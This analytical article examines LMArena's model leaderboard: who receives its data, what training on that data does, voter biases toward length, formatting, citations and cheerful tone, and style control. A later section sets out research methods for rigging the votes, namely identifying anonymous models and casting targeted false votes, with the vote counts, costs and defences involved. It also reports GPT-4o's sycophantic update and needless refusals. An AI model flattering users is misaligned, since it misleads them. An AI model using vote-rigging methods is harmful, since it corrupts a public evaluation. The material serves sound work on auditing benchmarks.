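The simulation shows that the problem can happen, but with numbers much more extreme than anything known about Arena. Few real models go from winning 10% of their battles against a rival to winning 80% when the subject changes. Arena's mix of prompts has also shifted more gradually. The audit found that Russian prompts rose from 8.8% of the total in April 2024 to 15.7% in December. The December figure comes only from battles involving Cohere's models, though visitors write their prompts before anyone knows which models will answer. If a model retired in April was 100 points stronger in Russian than in other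 languages, December's mix of prompts would have raised its score by about 7 points, enough to pass a close rival but not to reorder the whole list.

Larger jumps are possible when Arena changes its method. For example, models it retired before March 2026 have no votes from the battles it now draws from ordinary chats, where prompts are longer and harder.

Singh and colleagues also simulated seven models that were each compared with only some of the others, and found that the four weakest were ranked in the wrong order. Arena is probably less prone to this problem, because new models are compared with many established ones before those are retired, and the old battles still count.

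### Who receives the data

The audit estimated each provider's share of Arena's data from its public models' share of battles. By April 2025, Arena had collected about 3 million votes, each comparing two answers, for a total of about 6 million answers. OpenAI's models wrote 20.4% of these answers and Google's wrote 19.2%, or more than a million each. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together accounted for 62.8%, 68 times the share of leading academic and nonprofit laboratories, such as the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford and Princeton.

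The gap is much narrower per model. The paper's totals imply the following averages:

| Type of model | Number of models | Share of answers | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Open-source licence | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

A proprietary model produced about 1.4 times as many answers as an open-weight one, and 2.4 times as many as one with an open-source licence. Most of the difference between Google and a university therefore comes from how many models each has on the site, and the rest from sampling and retirement. The estimate leaves out private variants, so it probably understates the share of data that goes to companies that test many of them.

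Two developers with equal sampling rates could also receive very different amounts of data, depending on who hosts their models. A provider that runs its own model sees every prompt that Arena sends to it. If another company hosts an open model, the model's developer may see none of those prompts, and in 2025 it had to ask Arena for a sample of up to 20%.

Providers with more variants on Arena also receive more prompts. Cohere received 5.9% of the prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

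These prompts are probably less useful to the largest companies than their shares of the data suggest. Google and OpenAI already see enormous numbers of questions in their own chatbots, though they need Arena's votes for blind comparisons with rivals' answers. A university laboratory has neither the questions nor the comparisons, so a small amount of Arena data could help it more than a large amount helps Google.

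In 2024, LMSYS explained that it shared only 20% of Arena's data to limit overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a test instead of the general skill. It also promised that it would later make public any data a provider received, so the provider's only advantage was seeing it early.

The 2025 policy promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July that year. The current policy promises only to release "portions" of the data periodically. It still gives providers conversations from their private tests, but it no longer sets a 20% limit or promises that the public will see the same conversations later. Providers may therefore now receive conversations that are never made public.

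### Did open models get 8.8% or 40.9%?

In its reply to the audit, LMArena accused the paper of claiming that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. LMArena said the true figure for open models was 40.9%, but the two figures measure different things.

The smaller figure, 8.9% in the paper's latest version, covers only models with licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use. The paper puts Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which people can download but which come with their makers' own conditions, in a separate open-weight group, which has 29.7%. Together the two groups have 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. Differences in dates and in how a few licences were classified could easily explain the 2.3-point difference.

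In its April post, LMArena worded its figure slightly differently, as "nearly 41% of battles involving an open model". If that meant battles with at least one open model, open models would have filled only about 23% of places, well below the audit's estimate. LMArena more likely counted each model's appearances, as the audit did.

Both sides were therefore using nearly the same data. As LMArena argued, 8.8% is misleading as the share for all downloadable models, but models with the most permissive licences did get a small share, as the paper reported. Even that share overstates how much went to fully open projects, because an Apache or MIT licence doesn't oblige a developer to publish its training data.

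The 40.9% doesn't answer the complaint about small developers either, because Meta and Google make some of the best-known open-weight models.

### What training on Arena data does

To test whether access to the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each version was trained for the same number of steps, but Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

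The researchers compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's team selected from real users' questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Equivalent gap to Llama (points) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
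| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the paper's headline gain of 112%. With 500 prompts, chance could explain only a few percentage points of the change. MMLU scores were flat or slightly lower, and did not fall steadily as the share of Arena data rose.

LMArena objected that the experiment had nothing to do with votes. ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, GPT-4o. The paper's defence is that rankings on ArenaHard have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's own. But that correlation came from models trained in many different ways, and it might be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena conversations, if the training taught it habits that GPT-4o likes more than people do. LMArena is right that the experiment does not establish a 112% gain on Arena. Neither side has published a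 blind test with human voters, which would have settled the question.

The experiment also doesn't establish that the gains were specific to Arena. All three versions used the same amount of training data, so more Arena conversations meant fewer of Cohere's other examples. Any large set of real conversations might have improved the model's answers to real users' questions. The MMLU result doesn't rule this out, because practice at conversation rarely teaches a model the facts needed for a multiple-choice test. A fourth version, trained on conversations from a different chatbot, would have shown how much of the gain came from Arena's data.

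The gain may also differ in size for leading models. The researchers consider their estimate conservative, because they did little to optimise the training and because some companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data. But those companies also start with much better models and far more human feedback of other kinds, so each additional Arena conversation probably improves their models less. The experiment gives good reason to think Arena data helps a small model answer Arena-like prompts, but it is weak evidence of how much the data helps Google or OpenAI.

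### How often the same prompts return

Training on old Arena prompts would help most if the same prompts came back. The audit examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month eliminated 20% of the prompts on average, and 26.5% in March, the highest month. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again in January word for word, or 9% including near-identical wording.

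Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* reached a more reassuring conclusion from 355,575 battles between May and December 2024. It found that about 75% of each day's prompts differed significantly from every prompt on earlier days. The share fell to 65% when prompts were also compared with others from the same day, but rose to 80% after Arena removed repeated questions from the same visitor.

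Both studies found that between a fifth and a quarter of prompts were repeats, though they defined repeats differently, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest. Arena used a looser test of similarity, which counts more prompts as repeats, and compared each prompt with all those from earlier days. The audit required nearly the same wording but included repeats by the same visitor within a month.

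Many repeated prompts have little value to a laboratory. Arena found that 2.1% of prompts were greetings such as "hi". Others were popular puzzles that visitors try on each new model, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". Arena's filter against repeated prompts covers the most frequent 0.5% of them, so most of these repeats never affect the scores.

Without that filter, memorising prompts could have brought a moderate gain. If a provider had seen every December prompt and trained its model to win 70% of the battles that repeated one, instead of 50%, its overall win rate in January would have risen by about 1.5 percentage points, or 10 Arena points, because 7.3% of that month's prompts were repeats. The filter should reduce this gain considerably.

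New prompts can still be predictable. A visitor who asks for a cover letter for a nursing job may be the first to send those exact words, but a laboratory that has seen thousands of cover letter requests knows roughly what to expect and which kinds of answer have won. Arena's figures are good evidence that a provider can't do well just by memorising answers, but they don't rule out training a model for the kinds of question Arena's visitors tend to ask.

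## What people reward when they vote

A provider that knows which questions Arena's visitors tend to ask must still produce the answers they prefer, which may not be the correct ones. Suppose a visitor has a cake recipe for a 9-by-13-inch tin and asks whether a round 9-inch tin will do instead. Model A replies that the tins are the same size, under a bold heading, with five bullet points about greasing and baking times. Model B replies in one sentence that the round tin holds only about half as much. Model B is right, because the rectangular tin covers 117 square inches and the round one 64, but the visitor doesn't do the sum and votes for Model A. Surge AI, a company that sells human feedback to AI laboratories, found a similar vote on Arena.

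A vote records a preference, which is a choice between the answers shown. Preference differs from correctness, which means that an answer's claims are true regardless of who reads them; satisfaction, which means that the answer meets the reader's own standard; and usefulness, which means that it helps the reader finish the task. For example, a visitor might prefer Model A's baking instructions and be satisfied with them until the batter overflows the tin. By then the visitor has already voted, and Arena does not collect another vote.

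Preference and satisfaction can also come apart. Chen and colleagues describe a voter who sees two answers of perceived quality q_a and q_b and has a minimum standard r. The voter presses "both are bad" if

max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise picks the answer with the higher q. If r rises, complaints increase, but the better answer still wins. By August 2024 the average model on Arena would have scored about 78% against the average model of May 2023, a lead of about 220 points. Yet 20.6% of votes in August 2024 were "both are bad", compared with 19.4% in May 2023. The models had improved greatly without leaving voters any more satisfied. In this formula, q is the quality that the voter perceives, so an error the voter misses does not lower it.

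### Who votes and what they ask

Angelopoulos told Latent Space that about a quarter of Arena's users write software for a living. The company estimates this from surveys and the prompts people send, though he warned that survey results are biased towards people who reply. About half of the users were logged in at the time, which makes them easier to study.

Arena's released data contain more information about the prompts than about the voters. LMArena (2025) published about 140,000 battles from April to July 2025, in more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English. About a third of the prompts were classed as hard, and the shares of hard prompts and coding prompts had grown since the spring. About 70% of the votes were the first in their conversation. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised the score of Anthropic's Claude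 3.7 Sonnet, so a model's rank depends partly on how long people continue their conversations.

Even on the board for models that can search the web, only 19.3% of prompts were factual look-ups. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or help with a problem. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied that board's first seven weeks, with about 12,000 votes and users in 136 countries. The research team included Arena's founders.

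Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives more detail about the voters on a rival site, who are verified users of Scale's own chat service. Their median age was 31, 88.6% had a college degree, and only 7.4% were 55 or older. Arena's voters may differ, but they also sought out a website for trying AI models. Both sites probably have few voters who left school early, are older, or use AI only through software at work.

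Tasks involving patient notes, contracts or company accounts are probably rare on Arena, because it advises visitors not to type in sensitive information. Work that takes days to check is probably scarce too, since people vote after one reading.

An overall ranking may not reflect any particular voter's preferences. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. The correlation between a user's own ranking and the overall one averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

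Much of this gap could be noise. The users averaged 59 different prompts each, spread over about 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. A score based on six battles has a standard error of about 140 points. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, even a user who agreed perfectly with the crowd would produce a ranking that correlated with the crowd's at about 0.58. The very low Bradley–Terry figure probably has a similar cause, because a model that wins all six of its battles gets an extreme score. People surely differ in what they like, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

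### Length, formatting and citations

Longer answers win more often. On Scale's site, an answer that was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale's voters also favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measured the length of each answer in Arena's own data and counted its headings, lists and pieces of bold text. Length had about eight times as much influence on votes as lists, the next strongest feature.

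Formatting mattered more in a French study. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes that picked a winner on Compar:IA, a French government voting site where the first author works. Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most consistent links with winning. The link with bold text was about five times as strong when people voted after one question as after several. Longer conversations may help people look past formatting, but people who continue a conversation may also differ from those who stop.

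The table converts the studies' results to a common form, showing how often an answer would win an otherwise even battle if it had one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer. The studies measure the features in slightly different ways, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Feature | Study | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length, Arena's text board | LMSYS | 56% |
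| Length, answers with web search | Miroyan and colleagues | 58% |
| Length, factual look-ups only | Miroyan and colleagues | 54% |
| Number of sources cited | Miroyan and colleagues | 55% |
| Length, French votes | Zilinskas and colleagues | 52% |
| Bold text, French votes | Zilinskas and colleagues | 53% |
| Varied vocabulary, French votes | Zilinskas and colleagues | 54% |

These advantages make little difference in a single battle but a large one in a ranking. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 43 points, six times Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026.

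Style also predicts winners when two models are about equally strong. Liu (2026) gave a program only 11 surface features, such as word count and number of headings, from about 98,000 Arena battles. When it compared a random winning answer with a random losing one, it scored the winner higher 65.6% of the time. For closely matched models the figure fell to 58.5%, but knowing which models were competing gave only 53%. Liu's conclusion that the top of the leaderboard had become "a beauty pageant" goes too far, because 58.5% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and some surface features, such as clear paragraphs, are part of a good answer.

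More worryingly, voters favored answers with more citations even when those citations were irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues used an AI model to check whether each cited web page in 800 conversations supported the claim beside it. Answers with more supporting citations won more often (a coefficient of 0.285), but the effect was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). Most voters presumably did not open the links, so they rewarded answers that merely looked well supported.

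### Tone, flattery and refusals

Cheerful answers also do well. Arena had an AI model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. A positive tone still helped after Arena accounted for which model wrote each answer, a check that matters because stronger models may have been more cheerful.

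Flattery is harder to measure. Liu's features included a flattery score, which did not predict which answer won (p = 0.72, meaning a link that strong would often appear by chance). But a score based on surface features can probably detect an opening compliment and miss an answer that agrees with the visitor's mistaken belief, so the result is weak evidence that flattery doesn't sway voters.

User approval misled OpenAI in a case that did not involve Arena's rankings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

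OpenAI released the new version after automatic evaluations looked good and a small share of users seemed to like it in a trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. Each flattering reply may have pleased the person who received it, but the harm, which a vote on a single answer can't capture, became clear only after people had used the model for several days and compared their experiences.

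Refusals cause a similar problem. If a visitor asks for help with a scam and one model declines, the visitor will probably vote for the other model. The same happens when a model needlessly refuses a harmless request. The two votes look identical, although only the needless refusal was a mistake. LMSYS suggested that its method could count words typical of refusals, but the first version did not.

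### How style control works

Arena responded to these findings with style control, which adds terms for presentation to the Bradley–Terry calculation. The first version dates from August 2024.

1. For each battle, count the tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text in both answers.
2. For each feature, divide the difference between the two answers by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.
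3. Put the results on a common scale, so that the features can be compared.
4. Find the model strengths and style effects that together make the actual votes most probable.

With these terms, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

Here β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, each z is the difference in one style feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. Arena converts the β values into scores and leaves out the γ terms, so the scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

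Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are typically one unit longer on the common scale. LMSYS estimated the effect of length at 0.249, or 43 points per unit. Style control therefore attributes 43 points of the lead to length, leaving model A 27 points ahead, with a 54% chance of winning.

In August 2024, style control moved OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to its leaderboard data page.

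The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the better one. A long answer may win because it looks thorough or because it is thorough, and the calculation treats both kinds of win alike, a problem LMSYS acknowledged in 2024. On Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, switching on style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Calling that an improvement assumes that GPT-5.3 is the stronger model. In the French study, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings of 38 models with Epoch AI's combined index of test results. The correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70 when they controlled for formatting, and to 0.64 when they also controlled for length and language.

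The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 is well within what chance could produce, so controlling for formatting neither helped nor clearly hurt. A better test would show voters the same content in different layouts.

Style control also assumes that each feature has the same effect on every type of query, but length counted less than half as much for factual look-ups as for searches overall. More importantly, style control can adjust only for the features it measures. Suppose both replies about the cake tin had been one plain sentence of equal length, and the false one had won because it sounded more certain. Every z would be zero, and the calculation would attribute the whole win to the strength of the model that gave the false reply.

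### Surge AI's attack

In early January 2026, a post by Surge AI drew wide attention after it was shared on the programmers' forum Hacker News as *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. Surge argued that Arena's voters skim both answers for about two seconds and pick whichever looks better, so a laboratory can rank higher by using longer answers, bold text and emojis. Surge's staff reread 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

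Surge gave two examples besides Meta's experimental Maverick, the cake tin and a visitor's question about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer to that question placed the line at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz.

Surge's 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret because the company did not explain how it chose the votes or which options its raters had. If raters had to pick one of the two answers, disagreeing half the time would mean that Arena's votes were no better than coin flips, which is hard to believe because coin flips could not produce a stable ranking. If they could also choose a tie or reject both answers, 52% may be ordinary. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 10,461 comparisons judged by both paid crowd workers and screened experts, and found that two experts looking at the same pair of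 answers disagreed 50.1% of the time.

Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 battles from Search Arena. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 59% to 77%. Votes therefore predict an expert's choice better than guessing does, but an expert would often choose differently.

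Surge's claim about skimming may be exaggerated. *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller voting site that ran for four days at a research conference and online, counted a vote only if the voter had taken long enough to read both answers. After that check and some further filtering, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained, so at most about a quarter were cast too fast. In a second round, 91% of votes passed. Voters also passed 100 of 102 tests in which one answer was off-topic. Visitors to a research conference are probably more careful than Arena's voters, but these results make it unlikely that nearly everyone skims.

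Surge also has a commercial interest, because its paid raters compete with Arena for the same budgets. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* lists Surge among the companies whose public benchmarks help sell their research, data or evaluation products. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter objected that paying raters doesn't solve the problem either, because they aim for the highest payout rather than the most careful judgement.

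Its central complaint has better support from researchers who don't sell ratings. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models rate deliberately flawed answers. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had bad grammar. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 chatbot conversations. Twelve replies contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that whether voters penalize an error depends on what they already know.

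Whether voters' errors change a ranking depends on how close the models are. When Jha's crowd workers were unanimous about a pair and so were the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. They still ranked the six models identically, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. But switching from one group to the other typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points, or about 13 Arena points. Jha estimates that such shifts would change at least one position in a ranking of ten models 86% of the time, and almost certainly would in a ranking of twenty. On Arena's much longer list, voters and experts would probably agree about which models are near the top and bottom, but not about which comes first.

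### What preference can measure

Arena's main defence is that its visitors judge answers to their own questions. A visitor who asks for a speech for a sister's wedding, unlike an outside expert, knows the sister. Miroyan and colleagues make this point to explain why they don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Angelopoulos contrasted Arena with a video ranking by Artificial Analysis, whose voters compare clips made in advance from other people's prompts.

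Preference is also reasonable to measure for its own sake. Most of the questions people bring have no single right answer. Two competent drafts of a wedding speech, for example, may differ only in which one the speaker would rather give, and a vote captures that better than a test. Arena's *FAQ* says that good evaluation should reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion". This argument is weaker when an answer can be false. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) points out that rankings based on votes put little pressure on models to be correct, honest or safe, and voters may not notice a serious error in an answer about a tax return.

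Arena has tried to narrow this gap by ranking models separately on harder questions. Its expert ranking, launched in November 2025, counts only the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena also has occupational rankings, based on prompts from particular kinds of work. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the general and expert scores of 139 models as of 1 December 2025, with style control.

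| Model | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 |

xAI's Grok 4.1 led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts, which is close to a tie, but Claude led by 105 points on expert prompts and would win about 65% of those battles. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost 9. On Scale's own site, longer reasoning similarly helped Claude models on difficult prompts but made little difference on easy ones. Everyday questions may therefore hide real differences between models, because several models already answer them well enough.

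The expert ranking makes Arena more informative for buyers who need a model for difficult work, because an expert can spot a wrong drug dose or a flawed proof that most visitors would miss. But it still measures preference. Like other visitors, experts vote soon after reading and may prefer the more polished of two answers when they can't check either one. Each specialised ranking uses only part of the votes, so its margins of error are wider.

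## Manipulated votes and fragile rankings

Honest voters, whether experts or casual visitors, may disagree about an answer, but each votes for the one they prefer. A dishonest voter ignores the answers and votes to move a particular model up or down. A ranking is manipulated if dishonest votes have changed it, and fragile if a few honest votes decide the order. For example, if two models have the same score, one visitor who prefers the first model's limerick can put that model ahead.

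Filters against cheats can't fix a fragile ranking. Fragility does help cheats, though, because a narrow lead takes fewer false votes to overturn.

### Recognising a hidden model

Voting is blind, so a fan of Claude who can't tell which answer Claude wrote has to guess. Over many battles, these guesses help Claude about as often as they hurt it. This protection fails if voters can recognise a model from its answers.

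Arena discards conversations in which a model gives its name, but models can also be recognized by their writing habits. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple programs to judge whether an answer came from a particular model. For most of the models they tested, the programs were right more than 95% of the time. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested a program on the harder task of picking which of 25 models wrote an answer. It was right about 79% of the time. It also correctly identified which model wrote 91% of 360 answers that three models had given on Arena's own site.

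Models were still recognisable in 2026, at least informally. In *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, Castle, which sells protection against automated accounts, describes a small test on Arena in which Google's and Anthropic's answers often looked noticeably different.

Both research teams told Arena about the weakness in the summer or early autumn of 2024, before they published. Google researchers worked on the first study, by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, and Arena's co-founders Angelopoulos and Stoica were among its co-authors. The co-founders had inside knowledge of Arena's defences, but they also had an interest in showing that the defences could work.

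### False votes in simulation

The two teams simulated false voting using about 1.7 million past Arena votes covering 129 models, so the live ranking never changed. Huang, Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who recognises the target model 95% of the time and votes only when that model seems to be present. They recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles.

| Model | Move | False votes | Battles needed |
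|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more battles than votes because a given model rarely appears. If Arena shows 129 models equally often, each takes part in about one battle in 65. A model is also harder to move if it already has many honest votes. GPT-4o was hard to push down partly because it had 77,509 of them, while LLaMA 13B had only 2,443. According to the paper's text, moving a leading model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. That is true of six of the eight one-place moves among the top five, but the other two took 1,236 and 3,125 votes.

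Min and colleagues gave their attacker 20,000 battles and six target models, which started around 92nd place on average. Voting only when the target appeared raised it about four places. Voting in every battle raised it about ten, because a vote between two models also slightly shifts the Bradley–Terry scores of others. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

The studies count votes differently, so their results are closer than their headline numbers. In 20,000 battles, one model out of 129 would appear about 310 times, so Min and colleagues' four-place gain took roughly 310 votes on the target itself. That is close to the 381 votes that lifted LLaMA 13B four places. Their abstract mentions "hundreds" of false votes, but the ten-place gain took 20,000 and happened in the lower half of the list, where few buyers look.

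A more realistic simulation, with 25 models, imperfect recognition and other people voting at the same time, produced smaller gains. An attacker who knew the full voting history gained about five places, and one who knew only the public scores gained about three. By publishing only a small fraction of its votes, Arena therefore withholds useful information from attackers as well as auditors.

### Defences

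Min and colleagues tested three defences. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack. Comparing each user's votes with other users' votes caught careless attackers but missed those who behaved more like ordinary voters. The third defence discarded votes against strong favourites. At its strictest setting, which discarded votes against any model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the better attacks still gained six or seven places, down from nine or ten.

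That method would also distort a ranking built from honest votes. If model A really beats model B 75% of the time, the filter deletes all of B's wins, and A seems to win every battle.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues measured defences by how much they would raise the cost of an attack. They estimated that an attack would cost about $440 with no defences, nearly all of it for building the recognition program. They estimated that if Arena counted each prompt only once, each battle would cost the attacker about $2.20. The 206,000 battles that took Claude from fifth to first would then cost about $450,000. That figure doesn't apply to the live site, because Arena's filter limits only the most common prompts. Counting each prompt only once would also be a weaker defence against a model that is easy to recognise whatever the question.

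The paper also considers publishing slightly altered scores, which would expose attackers who vote in line with the public ranking to look normal. Larger alterations catch more attackers but put more models in the wrong place, so the method is poorly suited to a board whose leaders are a few points apart. The paper concludes that no defence can stop a rich attacker who hires enough people to vote, so the aim is to make cheating expensive.

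By early 2025 Arena had bot protection, limits on how often one visitor could vote, and checks for malicious users. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. It added a filter for statistically abnormal voters in September 2025. Logins make false accounts harder to create, but they may also change who votes or what people are willing to ask. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 doesn't describe any defence against false votes.

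### What has happened on the live site

In January 2025, Arena stated in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard, though attempts could have gone undetected.

An anonymous forum user claimed to have cast automated votes on Arena and bet on the resulting ranking. Other users put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena replied that its protections would have filtered out such votes, but it did not confirm that it had found and removed these ones. Without account records, outsiders can't tell whether the votes counted or whether the user simply bet on the right model.

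Nobody has publicly proved that false votes changed Arena's live ranking. The simulations show that a poorly protected board would be easy to manipulate, but they don't test the defences Arena has added since.

### Rankings that depend on a few honest votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team at MIT and IBM, examines how few existing votes must be removed to change a ranking. The team used a fast approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and recalculated the scores exactly. The ranking changes they report are therefore certain, though removing even fewer votes might have been enough.

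| Data | Votes or matches | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, web search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Men's professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, judged by experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On the text board, removing two votes put one preview version of GPT-4 ahead of another. Removing three votes changed which model came fifth. These results are based on older public data releases, and the live board has far more votes.

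Both of the decisive votes were losses by the same GPT-4 version, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have extra influence because the calculation compares each result with its prediction. A loss falls 0.5 wins short of the prediction in an even battle, but 0.95 wins short in a battle the model was expected to win 95% of the time. If the GPT-4 version had 4,000 votes, deleting two such upsets would raise its score by about 0.4 points, so the two versions must have been nearly tied beforehand.

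Two votes couldn't overturn a clear lead. Gemini 4 Argon trailed Gemini 4 Carbon by 7 points in November 2026. If Argon had 40,000 votes at the time, mostly against models of similar strength, someone would have to delete about 800 of its losses, or 2% of its votes, to bring it level. Those 800 votes would still be less than 0.01% of all the votes on the board.

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking holds up better because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench compared only six models, and the leaders' scores may simply have been further apart. The researchers also found that rankings are more sensitive when scores are close. Basketball supports the explanation based on close scores, because its results don't depend on anyone's taste, yet removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changes the top-ranked team. Replacing Arena's voters with an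 AI judge didn't clearly help, since removing nine of 49,938 AI judgements on its text data changed the leader.

The test selects the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, a set that random removal would almost never hit. It is most useful as a warning that first place may depend on very few votes. Accounting for margins of error doesn't entirely remove the problem. In some of the data, a model that ranked first alone no longer did so after the researchers removed a small share of votes.

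### What a tie should look like

Ranks are less stable than scores because a small change in score can move a model past several closely scored rivals. A three-point gain moves a model up four places if four rivals are within those three points, but leaves its rank unchanged if none are.

On 24 November 2026, three Google models led the text board without style control, according to *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) from DeFi Rate, a site that covers prediction markets. The margins below are assumed, and Neon's is wider because Google had released the model only six days earlier.

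| Model | Score | Assumed margin | Possible scores | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,539 | ±5 | 1,534–1,544 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,528 | ±5 | 1,523–1,533 | 2–3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,523 | ±10 | 1,513–1,533 | 2–3 |

A clear leaderboard would show "2–3" for both Argon and Neon, and a headline would call them joint second. Arena also prints these ranges, but it puts them beside single positions, so readers still see one model in second place and the other in third.

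A small change in the margin of error can also shift the ranges abruptly. If Carbon's margin were ±7 instead of ±5, its possible scores would overlap with both rivals', and all three models would have a range of 1–3. Shared ranks can be wrong when Carbon overlaps with Argon, and Argon with Neon, but Carbon is clearly ahead of Neon. The three models are then not joint first, so a range for each describes their positions better.

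Checking whether margins overlap is also a stricter test than necessary. If two models each have a margin of ±5 points, their margins overlap until the gap reaches 10 points, but a direct comparison would confirm a lead of about 7 points at the same 95% confidence level. A leaderboard could also show the probability that each model is really ahead of the one ranked below it, which is what most readers want to know.

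### Who gains from a false vote

A model's provider has the most obvious motive to manipulate votes, because first place brings publicity. It can also recognise its own model's answers most easily, as Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out. But discovery would embarrass the provider and could drive away customers. Fans of a company have less to lose, but they gain little beyond satisfaction, so they are unlikely to vote in the tens of thousands of battles needed to change a model's rank by much.

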